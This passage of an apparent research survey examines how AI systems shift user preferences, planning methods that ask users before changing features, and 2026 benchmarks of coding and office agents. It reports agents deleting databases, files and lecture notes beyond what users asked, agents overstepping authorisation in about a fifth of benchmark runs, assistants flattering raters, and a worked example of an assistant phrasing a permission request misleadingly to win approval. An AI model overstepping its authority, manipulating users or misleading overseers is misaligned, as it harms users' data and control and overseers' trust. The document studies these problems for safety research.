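A penalty can also discourage good changes. Suppose a user takes up birdwatching after seeing a recommended video and loves it. The user probably would never have taken it up if shown random videos, so the new interest counts as a departure from natural tastes. At $\beta = 1$, the recommender gets little credit for showing more birdwatching videos, and a stricter penalty could reward it for discouraging the hobby. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

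Carey suggests choosing between the two approaches based on what the designers want to prevent. If they worry that the recommender will manipulate users, a path-specific objective removes its reason to do so and leaves people free to discover new interests. If they know how opinions ought to develop and want to prevent drift from any source, a penalty is more suitable. For example, it could lead a recommender to suppress posts by people trying to draw others into political extremism. The recommender would then be trying to control users' opinions, so if the designers chose the wrong baseline, it would actively enforce their mistake.

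Penalties can also be easier to measure than path-specific scores, which experiments generally can't determine. Carey points out that designers could penalise the difference between the overall spread of opinions under the recommender and under the baseline. They could measure this by randomly assigning users to one or the other. But if the recommender turned a thousand left-wing users right-wing and a thousand right-wing users left-wing, the overall spread would be the same, so the penalty would be zero.

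### A poet who gets what he wanted

Even with perfect measurements, designers still have to decide whose preferences the system should serve. This is difficult in the case of Derek, who hates being a poet once he becomes one. If the system serves his initial wish, 30 steps at −10 each total −300 by his new preferences, but every step counts as a success in the system's score.

Using natural shifts doesn't help Derek. Without the system, he would never become a poet and would still want to be one, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones. Real-time reward works better for him because it counts his unhappiness at each step, so a system maximizing it leaves him alone. But a system maximizing real-time reward also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

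In 2024, Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under eight such rules. The table shows the results for Bob, for Derek, and for a reader choosing between clickbait and ordinary articles over one or two steps.

| Rule, and whose judgment it uses | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: the person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Ordinary articles, then clickbait at the last step |
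| Final reward: the person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Ordinary articles |
| Initial reward: the person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts: the person they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward: the person at each step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary articles |
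| Myopic reward: the person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait while the reader trusts the site |
| Privileged reward: one version of the person that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD: every version of the person | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary articles |

Final reward is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight, but it ignores what the person wanted before the system influenced them. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chat assistants on human comparisons resembles this rule, because people judge a reply after reading it. A reply can then win the comparison by flattering them or hiding information.

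Maximising initial reward can also lead to what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in", in which a system keeps someone from developing new preferences. In one example, a person and a robot cook together in a video game. At first the person likes only delivering finished soup, but doing any task makes them enjoy it more. Putting one onion in a pot would raise their liking for that task from 0 to 0.5, so they would spend more time on onions. A robot that maximises their initial preferences therefore has a reason to block them from the onions, even when using one would improve the team's score. Similarly, a therapy chatbot could encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that a patient endorsed at the start, even if the patient would otherwise have come to question them.

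### Influence that every version of a person would accept

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy $\pi$ meets this condition if every version of the person that the system could bring about considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward the person would expect from $\pi$ when judging by the preferences in cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. ParetoUD then rejects a policy if another acceptable policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none.

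Unlike the constrained rule, this one allows the system to change people. Suppose a student values an algebra lesson at 1 beforehand, because she wants to pass an exam, and at 5 afterwards, because she has come to enjoy algebra. If she values having no lesson at 0 both before and after, she prefers the lesson both times, so the tutor may teach it. But if she dreads the lesson and values it at −1 beforehand, the rule forbids it, however much she would enjoy it later.

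That is a serious drawback, since people often use a tutor or therapist because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be the main benefit of such systems. In their example about exercise, every rule that leaves Bob alone to protect his original preferences would also stop an AI trainer from nudging Diana to exercise.

Someone might defend real-time reward by saying that the numbers for Bob are wrong. If he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step far below −100, and then converting him would never be worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could raise his numbers too. Each version could keep adjusting his numbers to outweigh the other's, and nothing in the model determines which version should prevail.

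The eight rules fail because different versions of the same person can disagree about almost everything the system might do. A rule that favors one version's preferences permits influence that another would reject, while a rule that requires agreement or forbids influence altogether may leave doing nothing as the only option. Of the eight, only ParetoUD guarantees that no version is worse off than without the system. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if ParetoUD permits no action, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

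Even doing nothing can be hard to define. A news site has to show something, so Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary articles as its default in the clickbait example and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, a reader who had already lost trust in the site would be the normal case, and winning back that trust would count as influence.

Their model also cannot directly express what people think about being changed. It records how much Diana likes exercise before and after a nudge, but she might want to become fitter and still object to a machine manipulating her into it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without first deciding which version of a person's preferences should count.

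### Choosing what to protect

Designers also have to decide which changes count as changes in preference. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants it, but few people would call that manipulation by the cook. Carroll and colleagues doubt that hunger, or a simple change of belief, should count. But current methods of learning what people want can't easily separate these from deeper preferences, because they rely only on a person's choices or ratings, which also reflect moods and mistakes.

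Users' beliefs are especially difficult for the designers of a chat assistant to handle. Suppose a user wants to take a medicine until the assistant explains that it is dangerous with another drug they are taking. If the designers protect everything that affects the user's choices, this explanation counts as interference. If they leave beliefs unprotected, the assistant might gain by telling the user something false. Carroll and colleagues mention the possibility of scoring each action by what the person would want if their beliefs were correct. The designers would then have to decide which beliefs are correct, and this is easier for drug interactions than for politics.

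Farquhar and colleagues' method can remove the incentive to influence whatever the designers decide is delicate, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether they chose well. A company could treat users' political opinions as delicate, but not their attachment to its product, and truthfully say that its system had no incentive to manipulate those opinions.

### Trained systems and the incentives of their objectives

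Even when designers choose well, an incentive diagram may be a poor guide to what a trained system does. Carey gives the example of an agent trained by Q-learning, which takes the action it estimates will bring the most reward.

If the agent is defined as the whole system and its goal as reward, the next state may lie on a path from its action to the reward, which allows a control incentive over that state. But the agent could instead be defined as only the part that picks the highest estimate. Its goal is then the estimate, which depends on the present state and action and not on what happens next. Under this definition, the agent has no control incentive over the next state, and any influence on it is a side effect. The physical system is the same in both cases, and its influence on the next state could be just as finely tuned to gaining reward.

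A recommender that picks the post with the highest predicted value could still favour posts that change users' opinions, if its predictions came from months of records in which users clicked more after their opinions had changed. A company could nonetheless use the second description to reassure its users, saying that its recommender merely picks posts this way and has no incentive to change anybody.

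Removing an incentive may also leave old behavior in place. Armstrong and Gorman note that their own and others' counterfactual methods often still allow an agent to choose a bad policy and remove only part of the reason to choose it. For example, a developer might train a chat assistant on user ratings, find that it flatters people, and continue training with a score that flattery can't affect. A flattering reply and an equally useful plain one would then earn the same score, so the training wouldn't push the assistant to stop flattering. To remove the flattery, the developer would need a score that penalized it.

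Training can also produce behaviour that the objective gives no reason for, as when agents in Krueger and colleagues' game kept cooperating. If a chat assistant learned to act on its beliefs about the grader, as later versions of o3 did, a path-specific objective would reliably change its behaviour only if the assistant understood how the score worked. If it still believed that changing users' minds earned reward, it might keep trying to change them.

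Path-specific objectives are also hard to apply in practice, because developers need to know either how the agent represents the effects of its actions or how users' preferences would develop naturally. Carey thinks this helps explain why only a handful of researchers had tried these ideas in practical experiments by 2024.

In theory, capable agents should have this knowledge. Carey cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned something about the environment's causal structure. But real systems don't cope with every possible change, and what they do know may be spread across millions of numerical weights, where developers can't easily read or alter it. The result also concerns the effects of actions, and doesn't imply that an agent knows what the same user would have done in a different situation,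 which is the knowledge a path-specific score requires.

Carey recommends that researchers start with a particular safety problem and use incentive diagrams where they help, rather than develop the diagrams first and then look for uses. For a recommender that might radicalise people, designers could use a diagram to find and remove obvious incentives before training. After training, they would still have to compare the recommender's users with a randomly chosen group who saw a different feed, and track users individually so that opposite changes didn't cancel out.

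## Asking before changing something: a planning method and how today's agents behave

Designers who use path-specific objectives or side-effect penalties have to decide in advance which changes matter. In a 2018 planning method by Zhang and colleagues, the agent asks the user instead. It follows the rule mentioned earlier, changing only what the user has explicitly permitted, but it also works out which permissions would be useful and picks a few to ask for.

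A user who tells a housekeeping robot to clean the kitchen expects the floor and the sink to change. She may have warned it about a priceless vase without thinking to mention the doors, and if the robot leaves one open, the cat can get out. Zhang and colleagues argue that users often lack the time, patience or foresight to list everything that matters, and that a robot that asked about every object would be unbearably tedious.

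### Free, locked and unknown features

The method describes the world as a list of features, such as the robot's position, whether each door is open and whether the carpet is clean. The robot sorts them into three groups:

- free features, which it knows it may change, such as its own position
- locked features, which it knows it must never change, such as the position of the vase
- unknown features, which nobody has told it about

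It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. It then looks for the plan with the highest total reward that leaves every locked and unknown feature alone. Zhang and colleagues find this plan with linear programming, a standard way of maximising a total within fixed limits. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions counting for less. The robot maximises

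$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,p(s' \mid s,a) + \mathbf{1}[s'=s_0] \quad \text{for every state } s',$$

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{wherever a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.}$$

The condition containing $\gamma$ ensures that the numbers describe a possible course of events. Apart from its starting state $s_0$, the robot can be in a state only as often as its actions bring it there. The last condition keeps it out of every state where it has changed something without permission.

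This is stricter than a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. It also rules out side effects, which a path-specific objective allows. But it works only if the robot knows exactly what its actions will do. Zhang and colleagues assume that it does, and that it is unsure only about which changes the user minds.

### Four routes to a switch

In their main example, a user asks a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The building has three doors, three boxes and a carpet. Door 1 is open and the other two are closed. Four routes are worth considering:

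| Route | What the robot would change on the way |
|---|---|
| 1 (fastest) | Makes the carpet dirty |
| 2 | Moves box 1 and opens door 2 |
| 3 | Moves box 2 and opens door 2 |
| 4 (slowest) | Walks round the boxes and opens door 2 |

The task implies that the robot may move around and change the switch. But nobody has told it whether it may dirty the carpet, open the doors or move the boxes, which might contain something fragile. Every route therefore requires permission for at least one of these actions.

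To find out which permissions could matter, the robot first plans as though all the unknown features were free, and chooses to cross the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet locked and chooses the route past box 1. If box 1 is locked too, it chooses the route past box 2, and if both boxes are locked, it takes the long way round. If the carpet and door 2 are both locked, no route remains. The relevant features are therefore the carpet, door 2, and boxes 1 and 2. The robot never asks about box 3 or door 3, because no set of answers would lead it to move that box or open that door.

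Four features, each either free or locked, have 16 possible combinations, but the robot has to make a plan for only five of those combinations. For example, once it knows that its plan with the carpet locked is the route past box 1, it doesn't need to check what happens if box 2 is locked too, because that route doesn't disturb box 2. In the worst case, though, each additional relevant feature doubles the number of plans it has to make.

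Suppose the robot asks about the carpet and door 2, and the user permits only the door. Route 4 is now safe, but it is the slowest, and the robot would save time if it were allowed to move a box. Zhang and colleagues focus on cases like this, where the robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once to look for a better one. It can ask about at most $k$ features, for example, "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?"

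### Choosing the question with the smallest regret

The robot doesn't know how the user will answer, so it judges each question by its worst-case regret. This is the most it could lose by asking that question instead of another of the same size:

$$\mathrm{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\,\big[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\big].$$

Here $c$ is the set of features the user would allow the robot to change, and $u(q,c)$ is the value of the robot's best safe plan after it asks question $q$ and hears the answer. $q'$ is any other question about $k$ features. The robot asks the question with the lowest $\mathrm{MR}$, which Zhang and colleagues call the minimax-regret query.

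Suppose the robot may ask about two of three carpets, A, B and C. A route that crosses both A and B has a penalty of 0, and one that crosses A but goes round B has a penalty of 1. A route that crosses only C has a penalty of 10, and one that avoids all three carpets has a penalty of 20.

| Carpets in the question | Worst case for this question | Cost after asking it | Cost after asking the best question | Regret |
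|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | The user would refuse A but allow C | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | The user would allow A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | The user would allow A and B but refuse C | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot should ask about A and C, even though the best route crosses A and B. Permission for B can save it only 1, while permission for C saves 10 if the user refuses A. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example to show how a simpler, greedy method goes wrong. The greedy method asks about the features on the best possible route, which here are A and B.

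They tested both methods on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets, in 1,500 trials. The robot could always reach the switch without crossing a carpet, but crossing carpets usually gave it a better route. The minimax-regret method found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search in every case where they compared the two, and it was much faster when the question covered several features. The greedy method was faster still. Its questions were about as good as the minimax-regret method's when the robot could ask about very few carpets or nearly all of them, but worse in between. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. The choice of method also mattered little when the user was likely to refuse or allow almost everything.

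Permissions are often conditional. A user may not mind the robot opening a door as long as it closes the door afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues added this possibility, the robot using the greedy method asked a two-part question about door 2 alone, namely whether it could open the door and whether it had to close it again. With the minimax-regret method, it asked about the door and the carpet. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open was less useful than permission to cross the carpet.

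In larger problems, the robot may have to take shortcuts when choosing a question. These can make the question less useful, but they don't make the plan unsafe, because the robot changes only features it knows to be free, whatever it asks.

### Asking until the robot finds a safe plan or rules one out

The 2018 method for choosing a question needs a safe plan to start from, and in the building with the switch the robot doesn't have one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) handles this case by having the robot ask about one feature at a time until it either has a safe plan or knows that none exists. If the user refuses both the carpet and door 2, for example, the robot should stop and say that it can't reach the switch safely. The method also adds a condition that the robot must reach its goal, since otherwise standing still would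 count as a safe plan.

The robot starts with an estimate of how likely the user is to allow each change, and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average. In one example, two routes lead to a switch. Both require changing feature 1. The upper route also requires changing feature 2, and the lower one feature 3. The chance that the user will allow a change is 50% for feature 1 and 60% each for features 2 and 3.

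If the robot asks about feature 1 first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because half the time the user refuses and that one answer rules out both routes. A more obvious strategy is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it that the user is most likely to allow. That means starting with feature 2, which takes 2.24 questions on average.

Zhang and colleagues found a way to spot such questions without working through every possible conversation. They list the smallest sets of features that would block all routes if the user refused them. Here these are feature 1 alone, and features 2 and 3 together. To find a safe plan, the robot needs one permission from every blocking set. To rule a plan out, it needs one refusal on every route. Each feature $\phi$ gets a score for the progress that asking about it is likely to make towards either result:

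$$h(\phi) = p_{\text{free}}\,\frac{\text{blocking sets containing } \phi}{\text{blocking sets left}} + p_{\text{locked}}\,\frac{\text{routes containing } \phi}{\text{routes left}}.$$

Feature 1 is in one of the two blocking sets and on both routes, so it scores $0.5 \times \tfrac12 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$. Features 2 and 3 each score $0.6 \times \tfrac12 + 0.4 \times \tfrac12 = 0.5$, so the robot asks about feature 1.

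The score can be misleading when one result is much more likely than the other. If the user will allow feature 1 with probability 90% but features 2 and 3 with probability 10%, the formula still favours feature 1, and the robot needs 2.71 questions on average. Starting with features 2 and 3 would take 2.09 on average, because the robot will probably hear two refusals and can then stop. A slightly slower version of the method estimates how many questions remain after each possible answer and gets this case right.

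In simulations with up to 14 carpets, both versions asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, calculating that strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either version of the method. The slower version also did best on a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets, where the best strategy was impractical to calculate.

Both papers assume that the user understands the questions and answers correctly, and that permission for one feature reveals nothing about another. The last assumption makes the robot ask more questions than a person would, because someone told "don't move box 1, there's glass in it" would probably be careful with box 2 as well.

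### Agents that deleted more than anyone asked them to

Agents built on language models usually receive an instruction in ordinary words rather than a list of free and locked features. They have to work out the instruction's limits themselves, and some have got this badly wrong. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. In 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of the company PocketOS and a backup stored in the same place.

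More cases followed in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 4 November William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude got the files back because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

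Cross also describes a case from September in which the user did set an explicit limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had instructions to modify only a test copy of a project, but it deleted about 48,000 of the real files in 103 seconds. A Windows junction, a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another, had led the agent to misjudge where the test copy ended.

A rule against changing anything without permission would not have prevented this, because the agent apparently believed it was working inside the area it was allowed to change. The 2018 method would fail in the same way if the robot's map of the building were wrong. Backups and restricted access protect against such mistakes even when an agent doesn't detect them.

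Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents overstep their instructions in simulated work. News reports can't show how often this happens because they rarely cover tasks that go well.

### How often agents exceed their authorisation

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, introduce AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents stay within their authorisation scope, the actions that the principal has permitted in words or by clear implication. In the paper's opening example, Emily asks an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. She has lost nothing important, so the agent would pass a test that measured only harm. The researchers apply a standard from the law of agency and count this as a failure because Emily asked only for suggestions.

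They collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and built 286 tasks from them, in areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that go beyond what the user authorised. For instance, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent is allowed to read the forum but not to post there from the user's account. It is technically able to take the forbidden action but can finish the job without doing so.

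Four models attempted every task: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each ran at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and its judgment of whether the agent had overstepped matched a human's in 97 of 100 runs that both examined.

Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. The rate was 19.1% in runs where the agent completed the task, so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authorisation. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

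The researchers also compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. In 91 pairs, the forbidden action caused direct harm, such as lost money or a breach of privacy, in only one version. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs of the harmful version and 20.8% of runs of the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, one version contained a malicious message that told the agent to overstep or misrepresented what it was allowed to do, and the other contained an ordinary temptation, such as a shortcut that saved a few steps. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious message and 23.5% of runs with an ordinary temptation, so defences against attackers would miss much of the problem.

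### Does consulting the user help?

Agents in AuthorizationBench could contact the user at any time, and in 31.8% of runs they did so before completing the task. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. Adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user.

Asking may not have caused this difference. Agents may be more likely to ask when a task's limits are easy to notice, and they would be less likely to overstep on those tasks anyway. The size of the gap also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort overstepped in 15.3% of runs where it had consulted the user and 16.8% of the rest. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort, the figures were 2.6% and 21.4%, but it consulted the user in only 77 of 858 runs.

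The simulated user also made asking unusually effective. It was a language model instructed to refuse every proposal that went beyond the original task, whatever reason the agent gave, and it never extended the agent's authority. A real user might agree to a proposal without reading it carefully, be away from the computer or grow tired of the questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues say researchers should study real users before concluding that asking reduces overstepping.

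Many of the questions came too late to prevent the first violation. In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, and in 214 of these it made contact only after it had first overstepped. The 14.0% includes many such runs, because an agent that deletes the emails and then asks whether that was all right counts as having consulted the user if it hasn't yet finished the task. A developer who wants agents to ask would need to reward them for asking before they act, since rewarding every question would also reward those asked afterward.

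### Stating the limits in the instruction

Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Bench, which has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, to test coding agents on harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of a live system's passwords. A careful agent deletes the two rubbish files and asks about the rest. In the researchers' illustration, three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

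An action counts as overeager if the user hasn't authorised it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as a file of saved passwords. The researchers wrote 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. They tested Claude Code on both versions with three different models.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the consent statement | Overeager runs without it |
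|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Since nothing else changed between the versions, this is good evidence that stating the limits made agents respect them more often in these scenarios. A benchmark can therefore make agents look safer than they are if its instructions state limits that real users would leave unsaid.

The effect may be much smaller elsewhere. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand, according to the type of overstepping involved, and treat the increase as an upper limit on the effect. In the main set of 500, which also varied the wording, the files and the traps, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of runs without any indication of the limits and 11.8% with an explicit one, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers regenerated the paired scenarios with a different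 random seed, the rate for MiniMax-M2.7 without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

### An agent framework with far fewer violations

The largest differences in OverEager-Bench were between agent frameworks, the products in which the models run. The table shows how often each framework was overeager in the main set of scenarios when running the same three models.

| Framework | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
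|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |

OpenHands stayed between 0.2% and 4.5%, while the others ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. It also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, so its lower percentages didn't come from doing less. Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as asking before it continues and the others as more permissive, and they attribute the gap to this difference.

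Their own set-up casts doubt on that explanation, because they switched off confirmation prompts for the tests, including those in OpenHands. In one run, OpenHands did not ask before deleting a folder that contained a file marked "do not delete". The frameworks also differ in their standing instructions and tools, and any of these differences might account for the result. AuthorizationBench, which used a later version of OpenHands as one of its three harnesses, gives another reason for caution. Agents overstepped in 18.1% of runs with OpenHands, only slightly less often than in the other two harnesses (19.6% and 19.7%).

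OverEager-Bench may overstate the rates somewhat. It uses fixed rules to judge runs, and when people checked 50 runs, they agreed with only 19 of the 25 that had been marked as overeager. The disputed cases came from one type of scenario, which makes up 15 of the 500, so they can't account for most of the gap between frameworks.

### Changes that the tests don't record

Both benchmarks concern files, accounts and messages. They check for particular forbidden actions that leave a trace, such as a deleted file or a forum post, and don't measure changes to a user's beliefs or tastes. If an assistant talked a user out of a sensible plan, the log would contain only a conversation the user had wanted to have. In AuthorizationBench, the simulated user's instructions fixed its goals, so an agent could not have changed them. Runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, while a recommender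 may influence someone's tastes over months.

The planning method could in principle treat a user's opinion as a locked feature, but an agent can avoid changing a feature only if it can predict which actions would change it. The robot can predict that walking on a clean carpet will make it dirty, whereas a recommender can seldom predict which post will change a reader's mind. If the recommender had to avoid every post that might, it could have nothing left to show.

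## Should a system need explicit permission to alter a user's environment?

The planning robot that asks about carpets follows a strict rule, which is to change only what the user has explicitly permitted. Current agents often overstep such limits, but that doesn't settle whether the rule is a good one. The case for it has three premises:

1. A user's surroundings, such as their home, files and accounts, are theirs to decide about.
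2. Designers can't list every change that users would mind, so a score or a list of protected features can't replace asking.
3. An agent that exceeds its authority wrongs its principal, even if no harm follows.

All three are plausible, but each supports a weaker rule than it first appears to.

### Every action changes something

A system could not literally follow a rule that required explicit permission for every change to a user's environment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists side effects such as sending emails and deleting files, and adds that even generating text may use up the user's time and money. If generating text required permission, an assistant could never ask for it, because asking also requires generating text.

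But people can give permission for many changes at once. The 2025 edition calls the result a "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals an assistant may pursue, the side effects the user accepts and the points where the assistant must stop and check. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant first proposes flights on certain dates, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. Once the user agrees, the assistant can make all the bookings, but it has to ask again if it can't finish within those limits. OpenAI allowed no exception for actions that seemed to be in the user's interest.

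A user's permission is not always enough, because other people can also have a stake in the user's environment. A company owns its complaint form, for example, but customers depend on it. If the company tells its AI assistant to take the form down, the assistant acts within its authority by doing so, but customers lose a way to complain.

Opinions and tastes fit the first premise least well. Friends and novelists change people's minds all the time without asking. A recommender differs from a novelist because it adjusts to each person, usually without the person seeing it, and may score higher if the person changes. A defender of the rule could say that a system needs permission only for influence it gains from. The rule would then cover much the same cases as a control incentive does, and a path-specific recommender wouldn't need permission for its side effects.

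### Users can't foresee everything either

If designers can't predict which changes will matter, asking users for permission may seem pointless, since users usually know less about the system. Although a user can picture a dirty carpet, hardly anyone can picture how a year of seeing posts ranked by predicted comments will affect them.

The user does have the advantage of judging each change as it comes up, while designers have to anticipate everything before the system goes into use. The kitchen robot's owner forgot to mention the doors, but she would have known what to say if the robot had asked about one.

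Users also need less foresight if a system chooses changes they can undo. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them, so the user doesn't have to work out in advance which old emails might matter. OpenAI also suggested making backups, doing a dry run and recording how to reverse a change.

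None of this helps much with slow changes to a person. Nobody can back up a user's interests, and a user who has acquired a new interest may not want the old ones back. The second premise is therefore a better argument for asking permission to change a user's files than for asking permission to change their tastes, although designers most need help with tastes.

### Authority that nobody spelled out

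The third premise comes from the law of agency. Zhang and colleagues, who built AuthorizationBench, quote the American Law Institute, which defines agency as a "fiduciary relationship" in which the principal and agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent's most basic duty is to stay within the agreed scope. An agent that exceeds it weakens the user's control and trust whatever the outcome, and at work the user may have to answer for what the agent did. In one of Zhang and colleagues' harmless cases, an agent adds an emoji reaction to the user's own proposed code change, acting in the user's name without authority.

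However, the same body of law doesn't require explicit permission. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, an agent may also do what is necessary or incidental to its task. An assistant told to arrange a meeting may book a room. The third premise shows that unauthorised changes are wrong, but authority can be implied.

Implied authority works among people because they share much background knowledge and can usually tell when they are unsure. AI agents are less reliable, and in AuthorizationBench they overstepped in about a fifth of the runs. This is a reason for agents to ask for explicit permission when a wrong guess would do serious damage.

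A rough formula shows which changes to ask about. Let $p$ be the chance that the user would refuse, $L$ the loss if the agent makes an unwanted change, $w$ the wrong of acting without authority even when nothing is lost, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask when

$$p(L + w) > c.$$

Suppose $c$ is 1 and $w$ is 5.

| Change | $p$ | $L$ | $p(L+w)$ | Should the agent ask? |
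|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder with no backup | 1% | 1,000 | 10.05 | Yes |
| Rename a draft | 1% | 2 | 0.07 | No |
| Post a harmless comment in the user's name | 50% | 0 | 2.5 | Yes |

Someone who rejects the third premise would set $w$ to zero, and the agent would post the comment without asking. The first row doesn't depend on that premise, so people who disagree about agency law can still agree that the agent should ask before making large or irreversible changes.

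The formula's weakness is that the agent has to estimate $p$ and $L$. When Claude Code mistook real files for a test copy and deleted them, its estimate of $p$ would have been close to zero. Developers can reduce this risk by always requiring permission for some actions, whatever the agent believes about them. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI included hacking, deception, acquiring resources and creating sub-agents among these actions.

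### When people stop reading the questions

A system that asks for permission too often may get approval that means very little. OpenAI warned in 2025 that repeated confirmation requests for trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically.

Programmers show signs of this. Anthropic reported in a 2026 post on Claude Code's "auto mode" that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure rose above 40% for the most experienced. The 93% doesn't show that people approve requests unread, because most of the requests may have been sensible. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, so some of them may have stopped approving each step and started watching the work as a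 whole.

An agent can protect the user better by asking permission for fewer changes. Suppose it plans 100 changes, two of which the user would refuse. If it asks about all 100, and the user reads one request in ten and approves the rest unread, the user stops an average of 0.2 bad changes. If it asks about only the ten riskiest, including both bad ones, and the user reads eight in ten, the user stops an average of 1.6. Even if the agent wrongly leaves out one of the bad changes, the user stops an average of 0.8, four times as many as when it asks about everything.

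Standing permissions further reduce the number of questions, but they can outlast the situation the user had in mind. The 2025 edition required every scope to have a time limit, after which the assistant had to stop until somebody confirmed a new one. Sub-agents had to work under the same limits. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a later edition adds that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work.

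These measures deal with tired or inattentive users. They assume that the agent gains nothing from a careless yes.

### Permission as one more metric

Suppose the help desk's assistant still has its original score but now needs the company's permission to hide the complaint form. Hiding the form is worth 10 and fixing faults is worth 7. If the company refuses, the assistant fixes faults instead.

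The assistant could ask, "May I hide the complaint form, so that customers can't complain?" Say a manager would agree to this 5% of the time. The assistant could instead ask, "May I simplify the help pages to reduce complaints?" and the manager would agree 80% of the time. The average scores are

$$0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 7 = 7.15 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 7 = 9.4.$$

The permission rule stops the assistant from hiding the form on its own, but the assistant now gains 2.25 points by describing the plan misleadingly. In a causal influence diagram, the wording of the request affects the manager's answer, which affects the form, then the complaints, and then the score. So the assistant has a control incentive over the answer.

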